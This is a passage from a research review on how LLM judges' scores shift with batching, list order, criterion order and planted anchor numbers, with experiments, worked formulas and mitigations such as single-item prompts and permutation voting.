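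Hida and colleagues also added a sentence to the batched prompts stating the true share of relevant papers. This changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, so noise and slight changes of wording probably explain little of Llama's instability. The same sentence changed 0.9–9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so noise and wording changes may explain a good part of GPT-5-mini's instability.

In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the papers were relevant, Llama included more papers when they came in batches. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, the share it included fell by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend towards a moderate share of inclusions per batch, but with only one balanced review this is a guess. They also tested only one arrangement of batches, so they can't separate the effect of the papers' order from the effect of which papers were batched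 together.

An experiment on search results separates the effect of item order from the effect of which other items are in the prompt. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick out the documents in a batch that are relevant to a query. For each query, they took one document known to be relevant and placed it in 30 batches of ten. They did this in three ways: with the same documents in the same order every time, with the same documents shuffled, and with new documents each time.

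| Batches of ten | How often the model found the document | Average variance per query |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, same order | 0.28 | 0.062 |
| Same documents, shuffled | 0.28 | 0.103 |
| New documents, shuffled | 0.27 | 0.113 |

For a yes-or-no verdict, the chance that two runs disagree is about twice the variance, so it was about 12% when nothing changed, 21% when the order changed and 23% when the other documents changed too. Run-to-run noise accounted for 55% of the total variance, order for 36% and membership for 9%. Noise was much larger than in Xie and Alanwar's experiment because this model reasons in words before it answers and samples those words at random. The share for membership was similar in both experiments. In batches of two, order accounted for only 16%, so its effect grew with the length of the list.

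Frohmann and colleagues tested how order sensitivity affects results that depend on the scores. In one task, a model scored ten passages in one prompt, and a second model answered a question using the five highest-scoring passages. When an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B did the scoring, 22% of the answers changed between two orders of the same ten passages. In another task, the model scored candidate responses, and on 65% of the queries, whether a correct response got the top score depended on the order. This figure covers ten orders and would be lower for any two of them.

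### The order of criteria

A prompt can also ask a model to score one text on several criteria, and the order of those criteria can be changed. Xu and colleagues had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria, such as coherence and surprise, and news summaries on four. They reordered the criteria by rotating the list and its reverse, then ran a separate test for each criterion and model. In 58 of the 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its position in the list.

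The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on news summaries. Because these are shifts in the mean over all the texts, averaging a criterion's scores over many texts in one fixed order doesn't remove them. Yamamoto and Kuroki, by contrast, found that shuffling summaries mostly produced shifts that differed from summary to summary. The results may differ because a fixed list of criteria puts the same kind of score before a given criterion for every text. Xu and colleagues' rotations also kept the same criteria next to each other, so their gaps may come partly from the neighbouring criteria.

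Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt removes this effect. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare separate and joint scoring when a model's scores are used to train another model, and report that the choice affects both the quality of the judgements and the result of the training. But a prompt with one item and one criterion still contains a list if it describes each score level. Xu and colleagues found that reordering those descriptions alone changed which of four candidate responses ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

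Rankings of whole lists can also show position bias. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, needed to rank five texts by qualities such as humour. In preliminary tests, they gave GPT-4.1 all five at once in random order, and it ranked the first one lowest disproportionately often. The researchers switched to comparing the texts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

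### How accuracy can stay stable while decisions change

These results seem to conflict with the finding that batches of 25 to 100 items are safe. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1 to 1,000. Trained human coders had already agreed on the correct labels, which covered four variables, such as whether a tweet was relevant and what stance it took. For six of the eight models, accuracy was less than two points lower with batches of 100 than with single tweets. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points with batches of 250 or more, partly because much of their output was no longer in a usable format.

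Both findings can be right, because accuracy is a net figure. When a yes-or-no decision flips, it either corrects an error or creates one. Let f be the share of decisions that flip and a the change in accuracy. Then

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{f + a}{2}, \qquad \text{errors created} = \frac{f - a}{2}.$$

If batching flips 15% of decisions on a two-category variable and lowers accuracy by two points, it has corrected 6.5% of them and made 8.5% wrong. Validation against human labels would show only the two-point drop. With three or more categories this calculation doesn't quite hold, and accuracy can hide even more of the changes, since replacing one wrong label with another doesn't affect it.

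Xie and Alanwar's data fit this account. The smaller models' AUROC was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher in batches than on single items. On grading, Granite-3.3-8B's AUROC fell only from 0.717 to 0.686, while more than a fifth of its decisions changed from one partition to another. These models had error rates of 20–38%, so two runs with equal accuracy could have a flip rate anywhere from zero to a maximum of 41–74%, depending on the model.

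In one of Hida and colleagues' reviews, an overall measure improved even though most of the changed decisions got worse. They scored the models with F2, which combines precision (the share of included papers that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant papers that are included) and gives recall more weight. The review had 71 relevant papers out of 2,048, and batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46. Batching improved 29 decisions, all relevant papers that Llama newly included. It made 85 worse, because Llama also added 72 irrelevant papers and dropped 13 relevant ones it had included before. F2 rose because the net gain of 16 relevant papers outweighed the 72 extra papers that someone would have to read and discard. A reviewer might well accept that trade, despite losing the 13 relevant papers.

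Pipal and colleagues defend batching partly by comparing the loss it causes, two points, with the disagreement between their two human coders, who differed on 6–21% of the tweets, depending on the variable. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the loss is a net change, in which labels that improve offset labels that get worse, while the disagreement rate counts every difference. A better comparison would use the share of labels that batching changes. In Xie and Alanwar's harder tasks, that share was about as large as the disagreement between Pipal and colleagues' coders. It might be lower for the tweets, since the models and tasks were different. Pipal and colleagues don't report it, and they shuffled the tweets only once and ran each batch size once. Their raw outputs are public, so someone could count how many labels changed from one batch size to the next.

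Batching can change how many comments a model flags even when its accuracy is stable, which matters to people who only need totals. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments in the harm task as harmful when it graded them alone, but only 31% in batches. Its AUROC still rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the comments, so a general change in strictness doesn't affect it. A study of how common harmful comments are would have reached quite different answers with the two methods. The direction of the change can also differ between models on the same comments. In an earlier sample, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of comments that targeted a race when it graded them alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B flagged more of them in batches.

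### Which verdict is right

Xie and Alanwar assigned items to batches at random, so the flips beyond noise must come from the context. When an item has a correct answer and two decisions on it differ, one of them is wrong. The flip doesn't show which one, and the decision from a single-item prompt isn't necessarily the correct one.

Xie and Alanwar graded every item alone and in 15 random batches, took the majority decision from the batches, and compared both results with human labels. When the two decisions differed, the batched one matched the human label more than half the time in four of ten combinations of model and task, reaching 83% in one. In the other six, grading the item alone did at least as well.

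Batching also improved the four larger models' AUROC on harm, by 0.011 to 0.057. These models put 36–52% of comments on the same level when grading them one at a time, but only 21–39% on that level when grading in batches, and the extra spread helped separate harmful comments from harmless ones. Pipal and colleagues found that several models got better at sorting tweets by topic in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets show how the categories divide the material.

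An item's meaning sometimes depends on its neighbours. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that sea urchins destroy kelp if nothing eats them, but it doesn't mention otters. Its relevance becomes clear when another passage explains that otters control the urchins. Judgements of search results can therefore be better when they take the neighbouring results into account. This is a reason for scores to depend on which documents are in the prompt, but it is much harder to find a good reason why the order of the same ten documents should matter. The argument also doesn't apply to grading a student's answer, because the correct grade doesn't depend on what other students wrote.

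When models predict numbers from data, researchers can also check the answers against the data. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed language models two points on an unknown curve, told them which family of curves it came from, and asked for its height at other positions. They asked about each position in a separate prompt or about all of them in one. The joint prompts produced more coherent curves, but those curves fit the two given points less closely and were less often consistent with the stated family. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors carried forward from one number to the next.

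The joint format also made the models less responsive to instructions. When Lei and Cooper warned the models that two points can't determine the curve, answers to separate questions spread over a wider range, as they should, but the warning had much less effect in joint prompts. A consistent list of numbers can therefore be further from the evidence than more scattered answers to separate questions.

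### Larger and newer models

A bigger model isn't reliably more stable. Gemma-4-31B flipped 8.4% of decisions on harm and 5.9% on grading, compared with 13.0% and 10.7% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. But Qwen3-32B flipped almost as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B, and more than Qwen3-14B. In the earlier sample of comments, renaming the item labels changed 24.2% of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% for the 4-billion model and 1.1% for the 8-billion one. Batching changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% of decisions for the same three models. As these models got larger, sensitivity to trivial prompt changes nearly disappeared, while sensitivity to the other items fell by about half and then levelled off.

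There are few results for current frontier models. Xie and Alanwar's main experiments used nine models and Xu and colleagues tested six, all of them open-weight, while Pipal and colleagues measured only accuracy. Xie and Alanwar also ran a smaller test on Jev, the closed model that Yamamoto and Kuroki used. On two sets of Chinese comments, grading in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2% and 10.7% of Jev's decisions. Repeating the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

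The closest result to one for a frontier model comes from Frohmann and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-5.4 dated March 2026. It ranked search results better than any of the five small models they had trained. But after two different shuffles, the sets of documents that passed its cutoff overlapped by only 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the most stable trained model and 0.44 for an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B. When GPT-5.4 scored the ten passages for a second model to use, reordering them changed 9% of the answers, less than half the rate for Qwen3-4B. When it scored responses to select a preferred one and a rejected one for training another model, reordering changed the selected pair 49% of the time.

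These figures depend on the rule for breaking ties, because GPT-5.4 gave the same score to nearly half of all pairs of candidates. Frohmann and colleagues used a rule that ignores the order of the list. Ordinary sorting software often leaves tied items in list order, and under that rule the share of answers that changed rose from 9% to 20%, and the share of selected pairs that changed rose from 49% to 85%. Some of the instability may also be noise, because the researchers couldn't control the randomness of GPT-5.4's sampling.

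## Experiments that plant or edit a number in the prompt

Shuffling a list changes both the texts and numbers that come before an item. Planting one number in an otherwise unchanged prompt tests whether a number alone can shift a score.

### The standard design and the anchoring index

The usual experiment uses three versions of one question: a control with no extra number, one with a low anchor and one with a high anchor. Suppose the teacher asks a model to score an essay and it answers 72. She then starts again and tells the model that a random-number generator has produced 35. She asks first whether the essay deserves more or less than 35, then what score it deserves, and the model answers 66. When she repeats this with 95, it answers 78.

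The anchoring index divides the gap between the two anchored estimates, E, by the gap between the anchors, A:

$$\text{AI} = \frac{E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}} = \frac{78 - 66}{95 - 35} = 0.2.$$

An index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did, and a negative index means it moved the other way. If a model follows Hitczenko's weighted-average rule, the index equals the weight the model gives the anchor. The corresponding weight averaged 0.08 in his survey and was 0.3 in the three-item example.

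The index leaves out the control, so it can be small even when both anchors shift the score a lot in the same direction. If the anchored scores had been 58 and 62 instead of 66 and 78, the index would be only 0.07, even though each anchor would have lowered the essay's score by at least ten points.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compares a control with a single anchored version, which shows whether the number mattered but not how the effect depends on the number's size. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) takes logarithms of the estimates and the anchors, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally for a short river and a long one.

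### A previous score in a judge's prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the planted-number experiment closest to ordinary grading. It concerns drafts that a model judges, sends back for revision and judges again, possibly with the earlier score still in the prompt. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and answers to factual questions.

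The models saw each text in three conditions: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at four settings of randomness. Of the 192,000 requests, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the previous-score condition with the no-history condition. Cohen's d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

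| Model | Shift in score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

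For every model but Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the shift lies below zero, though only just for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The intervals are fairly wide (−1.14 to −0.25 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet) because the researchers calculated them by resampling the 20 texts. Resampling texts is the right choice because repeating a request, even thousands of times, doesn't show how much the score for a new text would shift. Scores fell by 0.05 on average for code reviews and by about 0.3 for the other three types of text.

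All the planted scores were failing scores, so the drop may have happened because the judge moved towards the number, or because it treated any failing score as evidence that something was wrong with the text. An anchor in the strict sense should have a larger effect the further it is from the score the judge would otherwise give, whereas evidence of a problem might have the same effect whatever the number.

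GPT-4.1's response to a previous score depended on the text. It gave one piece of creative writing 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the piece was a revision, and 4.36 on average when it was shown a previous score. Any previous score raised the probability that its answer began with a 4 from 7% to almost 100%, and it made practically no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9.

For one summary, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score depended on the value of the previous score, rising by 0.27 for each extra point. Its score fell from 4.25 to an average of 3.82, close to the 3.77 predicted by the weighted-average rule. That prediction puts a weight of 0.73 on the model's own 4.25 and 0.27 on the previous scores, which averaged 2.48.

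When the prompt warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, the size of the previous score no longer affected the new score for this summary, but the presence of the note still lowered it by 0.46. An index that compared only high and low anchors would have missed this drop and made the warning look fully effective. Each result comes from only one text, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common. Testing previous scores above the model's own would help to separate the explanations, because an anchor should then raise the score.

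### Why studies of anchoring disagree

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with a high or a low number as a hint. The answers were higher with the high hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the hints affected the answers, but the count doesn't show by how much, and a model may reasonably use a hint.

Work from 2025 found bigger differences between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found reasoning models less susceptible, in simulated negotiations where the seller tried to exploit anchoring.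 *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, while three other models gave the same answer in every run, whatever the anchor. Those three might still show anchoring on a question where their answers were less certain.

Jhang tested newer models on 50 factual questions, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same anchor either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. With the random-number version, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen's answers with the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its answers with the low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, was 0.04, which corresponds to answers about 3% apart. GPT-6.1 Sol and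 Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

Models therefore differ even when the questions and the index are the same. But part of the difference may come from how many of the answers each model can recall, because a model that can recall a mountain's height doesn't need to rely on a random number. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for that model.

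A judgement of quality has no such answer to look up. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had the two largest shifts in points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, shifted ten times as far as Llama-3.3-70B. Strong models' low indices on factual questions are therefore poor evidence that they would ignore a stray number when grading essays. However, the previous scores in that experiment also looked genuine, while Jhang's prompts said that the numbers were random. *AnchorBench*, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that Jhang cites, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones for this reason.

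Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers ask and measure. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model, the system prompt, the distance to the anchor, the way the prompt delivered it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so someone could easily pick a few versions and report robust anchoring, none or the reverse. The range doesn't show that all of these choices matter, because noise alone would separate the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates to some extent.

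### Certainty and accuracy

Whether a model resists an anchor because it is right or because it is sure is a separate question, and Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, designed an experiment to answer it. They took 50 factual questions, such as Mahatma Gandhi's age when he died, and put a sentence in front about a slot machine that had stopped on a low or a high number (64 or 79 for Gandhi). Six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned probabilities to nine candidate answers. The researchers measured how far the anchor changed these probabilities with the total variation distance,

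$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \left|P(y_i \mid \text{control}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor})\right|,$$

which is the share of the probability that moved from some answers to others. A model's certainty was the highest probability that it gave to any answer in the control.

More certain models moved less. Across all six, the distance was about 0.04 smaller for each one-standard-deviation increase in certainty. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty, so the anchor moved confidently wrong models about as much as confidently right ones. The relation between certainty and distance was stronger in models that were trained further after the basic stage of predicting text. The main results held when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions.

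Anchors may move confident models less partly because of arithmetic. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the anchor lowers one answer's internal score by one unit. If that answer's probability was 50%, it falls to 27%, a loss of 23 points. If it was 95%, it falls to 87.5%, a loss of 7.5 points. A confident model therefore need not have a special defence against anchors, though its certainty is no less useful as a warning sign.

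The distance also counts any change in the probabilities, even one away from the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, high anchors moved the estimate in their direction in 78–86% of cases, but low anchors did so in only 50–64%. At the bottom of that range, low anchors changed the answer in no consistent direction.

The finding about certainty fits Xie and Alanwar's result that uncertain verdicts flip more often. Nearby numbers probably have the most effect on scores for vague qualities, which a model rates with little certainty.

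### Whether a model anchors on its own earlier numbers

In a joint prompt, the model writes the numbers itself and has also read the text that goes with each one. Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of the numbers from the effect of the texts by editing the model's answers halfway through.

1. They put a target item in the middle or last slot of a prompt with 24 random neighbours and let the model grade the whole batch.
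2. They cut off the answer just before the target's grade.
3. They replaced the grades written so far with grades from a batch of different neighbours, or replaced the neighbours' texts with the texts from that batch, or both.
4. They read off the probability that the model now gave to each possible grade for the target.

When nothing was edited, this procedure reproduced the original verdict in 97.8–99.5% of cases. The ranges in the table cover five models on the harm and grading tasks.

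| Edit | Target decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Another batch's verdicts, same texts | 7–23% |
| Another batch's texts, same verdicts | 9–26% |
| Another batch's verdicts and texts | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those the neighbours got alone | 2–12% |
| Every neighbour's text replaced with a dash | 12–41% |

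The model's decisions depended on both the neighbours' texts and its own earlier verdicts. Swapping the verdicts while keeping the texts changed many decisions, and so did swapping the texts. If the model had used only one of the two, swapping the other would have changed nothing beyond noise.

The effects of swapping verdicts and swapping texts are not additive. For all ten combinations of model and task, swapping both changed fewer decisions than the two single swaps combined, and in seven it changed fewer than either single swap. One reason is that a single swap makes the prompt incoherent, since an insult may now carry the grade for a harmless remark. Xie and Alanwar found signs of this confusion when they compared four versions of each prompt, two in which verdicts and texts belonged together and two in which they didn't. In 8.7% of cases, the target's probabilities under the two matched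 versions were both higher, or both lower, than under the mismatched versions by more than 0.2. In nearly all of these cases, the model was less certain when given the mismatched versions.

The 7–23% of decisions that changed with swapped verdicts therefore probably include some that changed because the model was confused. A gentler test is to replace the earlier verdicts with those the same neighbours received when judged alone, since these at least fit the texts. This changed only 2–12% of decisions, but the replacement verdicts also differ less from the originals, so the smaller effect could reflect a smaller edit.

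A changed decision also doesn't show which way the target's grade moved. Lowering every earlier grade could lower the target's grade, as anchoring would, or raise it by contrast. The large effect of that edit shows that the model responds to the values of the earlier grades, not merely to their presence. Calling the effect anchoring would require evidence that the target's grade moves in the same direction as the edited grades.

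### Tracing an anchor inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the path that an anchor takes through a model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, which included the correct value and both anchors. A slot-machine sentence again supplied the anchor, and in the control a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. They measured

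$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor's option}),$$

where a logit is the internal score that the model gives to an answer before turning the scores into probabilities. The anchor lowered m in all four models they tested, two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, a high anchor raised the expected answer by 20% of the range that the options covered, compared with 2% in the instruction-tuned Llama.

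The researchers used attribution patching to find the parts responsible. Ordinary patching involves running the model on both prompts, copying one component's activity from one run into the other, and measuring how much the answer changes. A large model has too many components and connections to test one by one, so attribution patching estimates each effect from the change in activity and the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to that activity. The researchers then kept only the top-ranked parts at their control values, gave everything else its values from the anchored run, and checked how much of the original m this restored.

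They scored each method on how much of m it recovered across circuits of different sizes, with higher scores for recovering more of m with fewer parts. The best method for ranking connections between components scored 0.92–0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored 0.36–0.71. The effect of an anchor therefore seems to depend on particular routes through the network rather than on a few "biased" components that one could switch off.

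Low and high anchors acted through almost the same routes, with their influence spread over the layers in nearly identical proportions (correlations above 0.99). These routes lay in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama. Huang, Bie and colleagues had located anchoring in fairly early layers. Further training left the routes in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most, so a fix designed for one version of a model might not work on the next.

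Shapley values, a method from game theory, can measure the influence of each part of a prompt without examining the network's internals. The method adds and removes parts of the prompt in many combinations and credits each part with its average effect on the answer. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, which measured how much the field containing the anchor changes the probability of a model's answer. That work confirms that the number itself influences the answer, but it does not show how the model processes the number.

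Both slot-machine experiments leave open a simpler explanation than anchoring. Because the anchor was always one of the nine options, the model may just have become more likely to repeat a number it had recently seen. Repetition would also shift the average answer towards the anchor, but true anchoring should make the options between the correct value and the anchor more likely as well. In a list of scores, repetition would produce runs of identical scores, while anchoring would draw neighbouring scores closer together without making them equal.

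### From planted anchors to the order of a list

It is tempting to read an anchoring index as a forecast of how much a shuffled list will vary. The main obstacle is that a planted number may be evidence, and a sensible judge uses evidence. Suppose the model's own score for an essay has an error variance of σ², and an earlier judge's score has an independent error variance of τ². The most accurate weighted average gives the earlier score a weight of

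$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

If the model and the earlier judge are equally reliable, the model should give the earlier score a weight of one half. A model that would have given the essay 72 and sees an earlier score of 60 should then answer 66, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5 without any bias. The right index is zero only when the number is known to be random.

When a model follows an earlier label, it can be hard to tell whether it is making an error or being sensible, as an experiment on real labels shows. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. An older model had sorted them into three categories and got about half right. GPT-4.1 then judged them again. Of the 222 messages the older model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when the prompt left out the old label but only 11.3% when the prompt included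 it. For the 219 the older model had got right, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

These harms are real, but GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels, so relying on one could only hurt. In normal use, the old label would have been right half the time. GPT-4.1 did no better without labels, getting 48 of the first group and 167 of the second right, or 49% overall. The older model alone was right 52 times, and GPT-4.1 alone was right 48 times. A judge who knew this record would have been justified in giving the old label considerable weight.

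The same defence hardly applies when a model grades a list of essays. An earlier score for the same essay is evidence about that essay, but the previous essay's score shows at most how strict the grading has been. A model that has just given an excellent essay only 60 might sensibly give the next one a low score too, to hold both to the same standard. If someone edits the 60 to 90 and the next score rises, the model could be applying a consistent standard or simply anchoring on the number, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The distinction matters little to the teacher, because in either case an essay's score depends on how the model happened to grade the essays before it.

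The size of the effect doesn't carry over either. Most planted-anchor experiments supply one number just before the question, often one far from the model's own estimate. The tenth essay in a list follows nine numbers, most of them unremarkable. In Bahník's experiment with people, the preceding answer had a much weaker effect than a number in the question itself, and the same could be true of models. Kapetanovic and colleagues also planted only low scores, whereas items in a shuffled list follow both high and low scores.

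The verdict edits by Xie and Alanwar come closest to filling the gap, because the numbers appear exactly where the model's own would. But they measure whether a decision changed, not how far a score moved. An index for lists would require editing one item's score up and down in small steps, leaving its text unchanged, and measuring how many points the next item's score moves for each point of the edit.

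## Ways to keep direct scores and reduce the effect of order

A ranking isn't enough for someone who needs marks, prices or hours, but there are several ways to make direct scores depend less on the list. The simplest is to ask for each item's score in a separate prompt.

### One item per prompt

When a prompt contains only one item, there are no other items to affect its score, and its position can't affect the score either. If a teacher sends each of ten students' essays in a separate request, the order she sends them in doesn't change their scores.

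The usual objection is cost, because every request repeats the instructions. Prefix caching removes much of this cost. The server stores the model's internal state after the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text, and companies charge less for the reused part. Xie and Alanwar work out the saving in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and companies bill for. Let S be the length of the shared instructions, L the length of one item, k the number of items in a joint prompt, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. The input cost per item is then

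$$cS + L \;\text{ (single-item, cached)}, \qquad \frac{S}{k} + L \;\text{ (joint, uncached)}, \qquad \frac{cS}{k} + L \;\text{ (joint, cached)}.$$

Suppose the teacher's instructions and rubric take up 2,000 tokens and each essay 200. Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the full price for cached tokens on their current models, so c = 0.1.

| Method | Input cost per essay, in full-price tokens |
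|---|---|
| One essay per prompt, no cache | 2,200 |
| One essay per prompt, cached | 400 |
| 25 essays per prompt, no cache | 280 |
| 25 essays per prompt, cached | 208 |
| 25 essays per prompt, cached, in five different orders | 1,040 |

These figures leave out the model's answers and the one-time cost of filling the cache. Separate prompts still cost about twice as much as a cached joint prompt here, but with 1,000-token essays the gap would shrink to 1,200 against 1,008. All the shared text, including the request for a score, has to come before the essay. Companies cache an opening only if it meets a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Shorter instructions get no discount, though they also cost less to repeat.

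The model loses a common reference for its scale when it scores each essay without seeing weaker or stronger ones. It has to rely on its own idea of what a 70 looks like. The teacher can supply a reference by putting a few scored example essays in the instructions. Every essay then follows the same examples in the same order, so its score still doesn't depend on the rest of the pile. The examples may act as anchors, but they are the same for every essay.

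The only order effect left in a single-item prompt comes from the order of the score levels, and reference examples weaken it too. In a test by Xu and colleagues, two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut the spread of the models' position preferences by 34%. The bias was still detectable in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The test doesn't show how much examples help make scores from separate prompts comparable.

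### Averaging or voting over shuffled lists

If the items have to share a prompt, the teacher can shuffle them several times and combine the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, introduced this method for rankings and called it permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the list m times and leave the instructions unchanged.
2. Ask the model to rank each shuffled list.
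3. Measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders.
4. Return the ranking with the smallest total distance to the m rankings.

Suppose three runs rank three passages B-C-A, C-B-A and B-A-C. The ranking B-C-A disagrees with each of the other two on the order of one pair, for a total distance of 2. Every other ranking has a total of at least 3, so the method returns B-C-A.

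When GPT-4 ranked ten arithmetic expressions by value, using 20 shuffles raised the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the correct order from 0.835 to 0.896. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation rose from 0.087 to 0.242. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the gain from 20. Tang and colleagues also prove that the method finds the true ranking given enough runs, but the proof assumes that the model's mistakes are random. More shuffles won't help if the model misranks the same two items in every order.

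For scores, the equivalent is to average each item's score over runs that use different orders. Frohmann and colleagues did this with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B. Averaging over ten orders raised the overlap between the sets of documents that passed a cutoff, from 0.44 to 0.71, but took ten times as much computation.

For yes-or-no labels, *BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) runs each batch in several orders and takes the majority answer for each item. It also has the model mark each answer as confident or not, and drops an item once it has received the same confident answer twice in a row, which makes later prompts shorter. With batches of 32 and up to five rounds, GPT-4 used 19–31% of the input tokens that single-item prompts needed. Its accuracy on three tasks ranged from 0.4 points lower to 1.2 points higher than with single-item prompts. Each test set had only about 300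 items, so these differences amount to one to four answers.

Voting worked less well with a weaker model. GPT-3.5 answered 86.8% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly when given them one at a time, but only 70.0% in batches of 32. Seven rounds of voting raised the batched accuracy to 81.0%, but nine rounds raised it only to 77.8%. Lin and colleagues explain that wrong answers accumulate votes too. They also found that without early stopping, nine or more rounds could use more tokens than single-item prompts. Caching makes the comparison worse for voting. In the teacher's example, voting with only five orders costs more than twice as much as separate prompts.

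Xie and Alanwar measured how many individual decisions still depend on the batch, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. Five models graded the same items in two random partitions, with each batch in nine orders. They then counted how often an item's majority vote differed between the two partitions.

| Orders per vote | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
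| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Some of these flips remain because shuffling a batch never changes its membership, but more remain because averaging reduces flips slowly. Averaging an item's score over nine orders divides the variance due to order by nine, but flips grow with the square root of the variance, so they fall only by a factor of about three. A vote removes even fewer flips because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. Under Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, a vote over nine orders would leave 42–45% of flips even if membership had no effect. As the number of orders grows, flips in the model would level off at 4.5–8.9% of items, compared with 11–22% for a single order.

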